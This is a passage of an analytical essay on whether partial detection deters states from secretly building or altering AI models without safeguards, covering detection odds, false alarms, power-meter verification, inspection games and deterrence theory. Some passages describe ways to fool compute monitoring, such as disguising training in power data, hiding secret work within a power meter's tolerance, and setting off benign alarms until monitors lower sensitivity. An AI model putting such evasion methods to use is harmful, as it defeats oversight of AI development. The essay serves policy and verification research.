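A similar pattern appears over much shorter periods in the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, and up to 13% of training runs stayed hidden for a whole day. If each of the day's 288 observations had been a separate 27% chance of detection, practically no run would have stayed hidden that long. The difference may come partly from a stricter alarm setting for whole days, but it also suggests that a disguise that works for five minutes usually keeps working.

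Outsiders have less time to detect a short project. If the chance of exposure is 38% over a year and the rate is constant, it is about 4% over a month and less than 1% over a week. So for a project as short as removing a model's safeguards, most of the combined chance comes from insiders, who can still talk years later. The other channels add much less than they would over a year.

### False alarms

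The formula counts only discoveries that are convincing by themselves. Most monitoring produces hints, and many hints have innocent explanations.

Suppose 100 sites look suspicious and one of them really hides a project. A sensor catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. On average it will flag the guilty site 0.9 times and about five innocent ones. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of guilt after a flag, compares these two numbers:

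P(guilty if flagged) = (0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 15%

So even this fairly good sensor is wrong about most of the sites it flags. If it has flagged the guilty site, inspectors could find it by visiting all six. The seven inspections a year that Washington wanted in the 1963 test-ban talks would have been enough. The three that Khrushchev offered would have given inspectors about an even chance of choosing the guilty site.

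Real searches would start with many more innocent sites. Data centres use a lot of electricity at a steady rate, but so do cryptocurrency mines. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a US government count of 137 American mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. A cooling tower on a small building is another sign. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. But the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so that 3% is still well over 100,000 buildings.

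A missing ownership record is also weak evidence of a secret project, because many of the chips whose owners Epoch AI could not identify probably belong to ordinary smaller companies.

At the false-alarm rate in Kimpson's one-chip test, sensors on 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, although that rate rests on a single alarm. Monitors could reduce the number by waiting until the sensors on all eight chips in a server went off together, since random errors would rarely coincide. But a software update might set off all eight at once.

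A state could run strange but permitted work to set off alarms until the monitors got used to them. If the monitors then made the sensors less sensitive, the state could start the forbidden work.

### A different kind of evidence

Suppose an engineer also reports the site that the sensor flagged, and that such reports are as accurate as the sensor. If the report and the sensor's alarm are independent, the chance that the site houses a secret project rises from 15% to 77%. A third independent signal of the same quality would raise it to 98%. This is the strongest case that weak signals add up, and it doesn't require any of them to be very reliable.

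Several weak signals add up to a strong one only if they have different innocent explanations. A cryptocurrency mine that set off a power meter would also set off a thermal camera, because the electricity it uses ends up as heat. If half of the innocent sites that set off the meter also set off the camera, two alarms would raise the chance of guilt to only 25%. A shared expectation among analysts can also make signals less independent than they look, as it did for American analysts of Iraq in 2003.

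Independent evidence can also be too weak if violations are very rare. If one site in 10,000 is guilty, a site that sets off two independent alarms may still have only a 3% chance of being the guilty one. The alarms are a good reason to investigate but a poor basis for an accusation.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows how much a different type of check can help. It uses measurements of Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much secret work a perfect power meter could miss. The energy a chip needs for one operation depends on its voltage, the data and the number format, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore run the declared work as efficiently as possible and use the saved energy for something else.

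In the worst case, the meter could not rule out secret work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the secret work may use a faster number format. One schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the worst case to 5.9% with the tightest additional restrictions, which included letting verifiers re-run the declared work under known conditions.

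That is a large improvement, but it might not be enough to stop a small project. If the same percentage applied to an eight-chip H100 server, the state could, in about 11 days, hide the 125 chip-hours needed to remove a model's safeguards.

Combining evidence also requires somebody to have all of it. A spy agency may have an intercepted message, a supplier may have noticed an odd request, and a journalist may have an anonymous tip. Each could reasonably consider that evidence too weak to act on. The agency is unlikely to show its intercept to the journalist, and the supplier's contract may prohibit it from talking to either. An international inspectorate could collect only the signals that governments and companies agreed to share. Citizens would probably see only what reached the press.

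### Measuring the chances with exercises

Governments could replace some of these guesses with measurements by staging hide-and-seek exercises. One team would hide a project, perhaps an altered model on a single server or an undeclared cluster of 1,000 chips, with a cover story and a small staff under orders to keep quiet. A second team would search for it with the tools real monitors would have. Some rounds should have no hidden project, so that referees could count false alarms.

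It would take dozens of rounds to learn much. If the searchers had a 10% chance of finding each project, they would fail in all 30 of 30 rounds only about 4% of the time. If their chance were 1%, this would happen about 74% of the time. Thirty failures in a row would be good evidence that the chance was well below 10%. Referees should also record which methods worked in each round, because this would show whether the channels tend to miss the same projects.

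Nuclear monitoring offers some precedents. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reported that the United States used ordinary explosives to imitate a nuclear test in a cavity that muffles the shock. The aim was to better detect such tests, which China allegedly conducts in secret. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, recalls the Joint Verification Experiments, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988. In 1990, the two countries agreed on stricter verification rules for underground tests. But Panda argues that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and such exercises wouldn't change that.

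Proposals for AI so far cover parts of the problem. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US government pay expert teams to try to tamper with leading companies' AI systems, to learn what defenders need to detect tampering. The proposal is modelled on a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American infrastructure and military networks. IFP recommends hardware testbeds, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre, which would help measure how well sensors work and how often they raise false alarms. The AI Futures Project says in *Additional research for Plan A* that more work could significantly improve its estimates for covert projects, and it is also considering prizes for follow-up research on the plan.

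A cheaper measurement would be to have two teams search separately for data centres and compare their lists. If each team found 100 sites and 80 were on both lists, the usual statistical estimate would be 125 sites in total, including five that both had missed. This method also assumes that one team's chance of finding a site doesn't depend on whether the other team found it. A well-hidden site would be hard for both teams to find, so the real number would probably be higher.

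Insiders are the hardest channel to test, and they have the largest share in the illustrative example. Exercises are a poor guide to whether insiders would report a real project, because participants know that nobody will go to prison. The sting operations Scher proposes could be a better guide, if investigators offered engineers a place in a fictitious secret project and counted how many reported the offer. But the engineers who matter most work for the suspected state, which would be very unlikely to let a foreign government test them this way.

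A government that ran such exercises would mostly learn how well its own searchers do against its own hiders. It would also have good reason to classify the results, because other states could learn from the projects its searchers missed how to hide their own.

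## Whether partial detection still deters

A state with a 40% chance of being discovered may still build a secret model, because it will also consider what the model is worth, whether others would believe the evidence, and how they would respond.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a state gains *G* if it gets away with the project and loses *L* if others punish it. If *q* is the chance of punishment, the expected value of going ahead is:

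(1 − q)G − qL

This is negative, so the state does better by holding back, when:

q > G ÷ (G + L)

Before anyone can punish the state, someone has to detect the project, convince others that it exists, and get them to respond. Suppose the chance of detection is 40%, the chance that the evidence then convinces others is 70%, and the chance that they then respond is 50%. The chance of punishment is 40% × 70% × 50% = 14%. If the state gains 10 units when it goes unpunished, the loss from punishment has to exceed about 61 units to deter it.

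The table shows how the required loss changes with other illustrative numbers.

| Case | Detected | Others convinced | Response | Chance of punishment | Loss needed to outweigh a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 40% | 70% | 50% | 14% | 61 |
| Detection twice as likely | 80% | 70% | 50% | 28% | 26 |
| Certain detection, timid response | 100% | 70% | 10% | 7% | 133 |
| Foreign spies who rarely share evidence | 40% | 10% | 50% | 2% | 490 |
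| A weaker state | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% | 10 |

Perfect monitoring with a weak response deters less than mediocre monitoring with a fairly firm one. The row for foreign spies assumes that the spies' government needs allies to punish the state building the model. If that government can do serious harm alone, it doesn't have to convince anyone else.

Deterrence depends on what the person making the decision stands to gain or lose. A president who uses an unrestricted model to stay in power might accept sanctions that cost the country billions. Foreign governments can usually hurt a country more easily than they can hurt its leader, but a domestic court or legislature that still works can remove the leader from office.

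The condition also assumes that nobody punishes a state that complies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), following the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that deterrence needs both a credible threat and a credible promise to leave a cooperative adversary alone. The paper is about American restraint towards rivals, but false alarms raise the same problem. If a compliant state still has a 5% chance of being punished, complying is less attractive, and the loss needed for deterrence in the example rises from 61 to about 96.

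### Random inspections

Game theorists have studied how well a small number of inspections can deter cheating. In a classic game devised by Melvin Dresher, an inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods. The other side can count the visits and decides whether and when to cheat.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general version. In the simplest case, the inspector can visit once in two months, and the penalty for being caught cheating is *b* times the gain. The inspector should visit in the first month with probability 1 ÷ (*b* + 2), or one in eight if the penalty is six times the gain. The state then does equally well by cheating at once or by waiting and cheating in the second month only if the inspector has already visited.

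Michael Maschler extended the model by having the inspector announce the odds of a visit in advance and commit to them, while keeping the dates secret. The state then obeys the rules as long as any visits remain, because cheating earlier gains it nothing. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, consider such a commitment a natural fit for inspections.

The remaining danger is that the visits run out early. With *m* visits over *n* months, von Stengel's solution implies that the chance of this is:

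C(n − 1, m) ÷ [bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m)]

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose *m* months out of *n*. If the penalty is six times the gain, the state's chance of getting at least one safe month in a year is 61% with one visit, 13% with three, and 0.02% with seven. In 1963 Khrushchev proposed three visits and Washington proposed seven, so under the game's assumptions the four extra visits would have been very valuable.

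Those assumptions are generous, because they make each visit certain to catch any violation that month, anywhere in the country, and every violation found certain to be punished. If an inspector at the right site instead has a 30% chance of recognising an altered model, and a finding leads to punishment 35% of the time, as in the first row of the table, the state's risk of punishment is only about 10%. A penalty six times the gain deters cheating only if that risk is above 14%, so the state would do better to cheat even if it knew the inspector was coming.

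A record of compliance doesn't show that inspections deter cheating. *Inspector Leadership*, a textbook chapter on inspection games, notes that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. Some may fear getting caught, but others may never have wanted to cheat.

### Certainty and severity

According to the deterrence condition, a heavy enough penalty can make up for poor detection. Research on crime gives some reason to doubt this. In *Deterrence*, a review of that research, Nagin concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, makes a stronger claim in its summary of Nagin's work, that even draconian punishment is ineffective if criminals think there is only a slim chance of getting caught.

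The studies that Nagin trusts most had mixed results. Under California's "three strikes" law, people who faced 25 years or more for another serious conviction had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who did not. But longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and young people in Florida did not noticeably change their behaviour at 18, when they became subject to the harsher adult courts. The clearest success was an experiment with people who owed court fines. Many paid when they faced an imminent and nearly certain spell in jail, even a short one.

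It is unclear whether these findings apply to governments. A defence ministry can spend months on a decision and employ analysts to estimate the risks, so it may take a small chance of disaster more seriously than a car thief does. Nuclear deterrence depends on severity in this way. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks, without saying exactly how destructive an attack would have to be, and that nobody has taken down the US power grid. This is consistent with severe threats deterring governments, though rivals may have had other reasons not to attack.

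Governments also have more reason than most criminals to expect no consequences if they are caught. People who are arrested usually go before a court, and there is no equivalent for a powerful state. Nagin stresses that the certainty of being caught deters only if unpleasant consequences follow. People in the fines experiment would have had little reason to pay if the only certain consequence had been another letter.

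### After detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought governments paid too much attention to detection and too little to what came next. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection would deter a state only if it expected the consequences to outweigh its gains. In a 1961 essay, "After Detection—What?", he added that a state might go ahead with a violation "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

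Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains Iklé's distinction between two kinds of military response to a violation. A "restorative" response returns the injured country to the position it would have been in without the agreement, usually by building whatever the other side has built. Iklé thought this was a poor deterrent because the cheat either gets ahead or ends up level, a view he summed up from the cheat's side as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response leaves the cheat worse off, but the injured country has to pay for a larger military and risk an arms race.

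The obvious restorative response to a secret unrestricted model is to build another one. This might satisfy two governments that worry about each other's military strength, but the citizens of both countries would be worse off. It is also unavailable to a government that doesn't want such a model. Roberts gives the example of biological weapons, which the United States had given up in 1969 and was not going to rebuild just because Russia had kept some.

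Iklé expected governments to avoid punishing a cheat, because the injured country might have other plans for the relationship and the public would soon forget. Britain and the United States did much the same when they kept quiet about the Soviet biological weapons programme to avoid weakening Gorbachev.

Forty years after Iklé's essay, Roberts found that the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many of them with bodies to deal with violations. Yet violators had rarely been brought back into compliance, except after a change of regime. States tended not to get involved when a violation did not threaten them. Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian countries showed little in Iraq's. This is a serious problem if a government uses an unrestricted model only to watch its own people, because other countries may not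 feel threatened enough to respond.

Doubts about the evidence also give governments an excuse not to act. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to convince many friendly countries. Roberts adds that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to act on it.

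A critic of Plan A similarly argued in 2026 that monitoring equipment can show that some computing power is unaccounted for, but a person has to decide whether the cause is an accounting error or a covert project. That person may be under great pressure to choose the harmless explanation. Plan A's incentives could make deliberate cheating not worthwhile, the critic said, but they can't stop leaders from interpreting ambiguous evidence in whatever way suits them. The plan's list of possible failures includes several in which the monitoring works but officials fail to act on it.

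Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. This would make it harder to invent excuses afterwards, though leaders would still have to decide whether the evidence met the agreed standard. The parties would also have to agree how many refusals a state could remove from a military model before it counted as a breach.

### Who would punish a nuclear-armed state

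Under the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the UN Security Council has the final say on violations. The United States and China, the two countries best able to build a secret model, can each veto the Council's decisions. Both also have nuclear weapons and large economies, so countries that tried to punish them would suffer.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals would sabotage a state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI before it succeeded. They would start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and perhaps wider hostilities. Rivals could also use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand inspections.

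Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM depends on stopping a project early rather than retaliating after an attack, although its name recalls mutual assured destruction. Their main example of what would justify sabotage is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human help. They argue that such projects are vulnerable because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily.

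MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence, including a red line that rivals can monitor and a threat large enough to outweigh the gain from crossing it. It concludes that AI progress is too gradual and unpredictable for rivals to know when someone has crossed the line. It also finds the argument about inspections circular, because the threat is supposed to win rivals inspections, but they would need inspections to know when to carry it out.

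MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restart from the last good copy of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached.

The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. In the deterrence condition, *L* is then close to zero, so *q* has to be close to 100%. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, even if no attack came, and that its rivals could escalate further if it carried on.

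Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* examines the comparison with nuclear deterrence. As Hendrycks and Khoja summarise one of his objections, he and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could reliably retaliate or tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. This may be true when sabotage would stop the project, but a government can't send much of a warning through an attack that looks like an equipment failure.

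*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to deterrence but warns that it may not last. If AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable.

None of this is much use against an altered copy of an existing model. The project has no large data centre to attack, and a file is easy to back up. A government would also find it very hard to justify bombing a nuclear-armed state over an altered model. MAIM is meant to deter attempts to build far more powerful AI, and its supporters do not claim that it would deter smaller projects.

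Other researchers prefer to reduce what a state can gain. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. A similar approach to unrestricted models would include better computer security against foreign hackers and stronger encryption of private messages. If such measures halved the gain in the main example, the required loss would also halve, to about 31. They would not depend on detecting the project, although a government intent on watching its own citizens could forbid the encryption.

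### When punishment comes too late

The main example assumes that punishment takes away the gain. But a state might alter a model in a day, use it to plan a cyberattack the next week, and face accusations years later. If it keeps the full gain even when punished, deterrence requires qL > G. With a 14% chance of punishment and a gain of 10, the loss must then exceed about 71 instead of 61.

Exposure also wouldn't get rid of the model. Inspectors can measure how much enriched uranium a country has handed over or blended down, but they can't confirm that it has deleted every copy of a file. A government could destroy one copy on camera and keep another on a portable drive.

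Leaders may expect to leave office before the punishment arrives. A leader with a 10% chance of losing office each year has a 53% chance of still being in office after six years, about as long as PRISM went unreported. A leader who cares only about losses suffered while in office would therefore discount a punishment six years away by almost half.

Governments can be slow to act even on information that nobody is hiding. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) reported in June that the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese AI models. It published them weeks or months after the models' release, even though the technical work was already finished.

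*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme version of this problem. In its mathematical model of a race to build human-level AI, the winner dominates everyone else, so the loser can't credibly threaten to strike back. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, each side can still retaliate after an attack, which makes waiting safer.

An unrestricted copy of today's models would not make a state too dominant to punish. Other countries could still impose sanctions or expel diplomats if they discovered such a small project after it was finished. The difficulty would be finding countries willing to do so.

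### How the need for secrecy limits a project

Even if partial detection doesn't prevent a project, it can make the project less useful. A state that fears that insiders will talk has to keep its team small and let very few people use the model. If it fears inspectors, it may have to do without most of its declared chips.

These limits matter most for mass surveillance, which needs hundreds or thousands of chips as well as analysts and police. Suppose secrecy restricts the state to a small hacking team and reduces its gain from 10 to 3. If the chance of punishment stayed at 14%, a loss of about 18 would deter it.

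But a smaller project is also harder to find. If the chance of detection fell from 40% to 10%, the chance of punishment would fall to 3.5%, and the required loss would rise to about 83. The state would be harder to deter from the small project than from the large one, even though the small project is worth less. So partial detection may do more to limit how widely a state uses an unrestricted model than to stop it from having one. That would benefit citizens worried about mass surveillance much more than a foreign government worried about hackers.

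Officials may also worry that a new government could open the files and prosecute them personally. After German reunification, courts convicted East German border guards of killing people who tried to cross the Berlin Wall, although the guards argued that East German law had allowed them to shoot. An engineer or police officer who remembers such cases might refuse to take part, or at least ask for written orders, which would leave more evidence.

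Recent American experience gives officials less reason to fear exposure. After newspapers revealed warrantless wiretapping, Congress passed a law in 2008 that protected the telephone companies involved from lawsuits. Nagin's research suggests that social and professional consequences might deter people more than legal penalties do. People fear arrest partly because they could lose their friends' respect or their standing at work, even without a severe sentence. An AI engineer who hopes to work for a private company one day might therefore fear being named in a newspaper, but a career intelligence officer, whose colleagues approve of the project, probably would not.

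Partial detection is more likely to deter weaker states, which rely more on foreign suppliers and are less able to withstand sanctions. In the table, a weaker state has a 51% chance of punishment, so a loss about as large as the gain is enough to deter it. But this advantage disappears if the state only needs to alter a published model on a server it already owns. Punishing weak states can also fail. Roberts wrote in 2001 that nearly a decade of effort had brought neither Iraq nor North Korea back into compliance.

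### False confidence and deeper secrecy

Weak monitoring could be worse than none if people trust it too much. Suppose citizens think there is an even chance that their government is hiding an unrestricted model. If monitors have a 40% chance of detecting such a model within a year, a year without a discovery should lower that estimate only to about 38%. But if people wrongly believe the chance of detection is 90%, they will lower it to about 9%. They may then see no need for stronger privacy laws or questions in the legislature.

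Roberts describes a similar danger for arms control. Some states might publicly stay in a treaty while secretly working on weapons, leaving a regime that "has weakened substantively but not visibly". The major powers would then make little effort to repair it, and a single shock could set off a rapid spread of weapons. For AI, that shock might come if one government's secret model were exposed and several others were then found to have been preparing their own.

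Governments can reduce this risk by publishing what their monitors can't detect. An inspectorate that certified a country's large data centres could say that it had not looked for altered models on small servers. But officials who have just negotiated a difficult agreement have a political reason to exaggerate what it covers.

Monitoring can also lead states to hide their projects more carefully. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals who spy on each other's AI work will respond with extreme secrecy and intensive counterespionage. They may also spread false information to make their progress look slower. Spying to check on a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its methods, so even a state with nothing to hide has a reason to tighten security.

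Partial detection may matter most for its effect on insiders. If reporters keep uncovering a government's arrangements with private AI companies, the government can move the work to a small military laboratory. It would lose some skill and speed, but nobody on the project would be free to quit and explain why.
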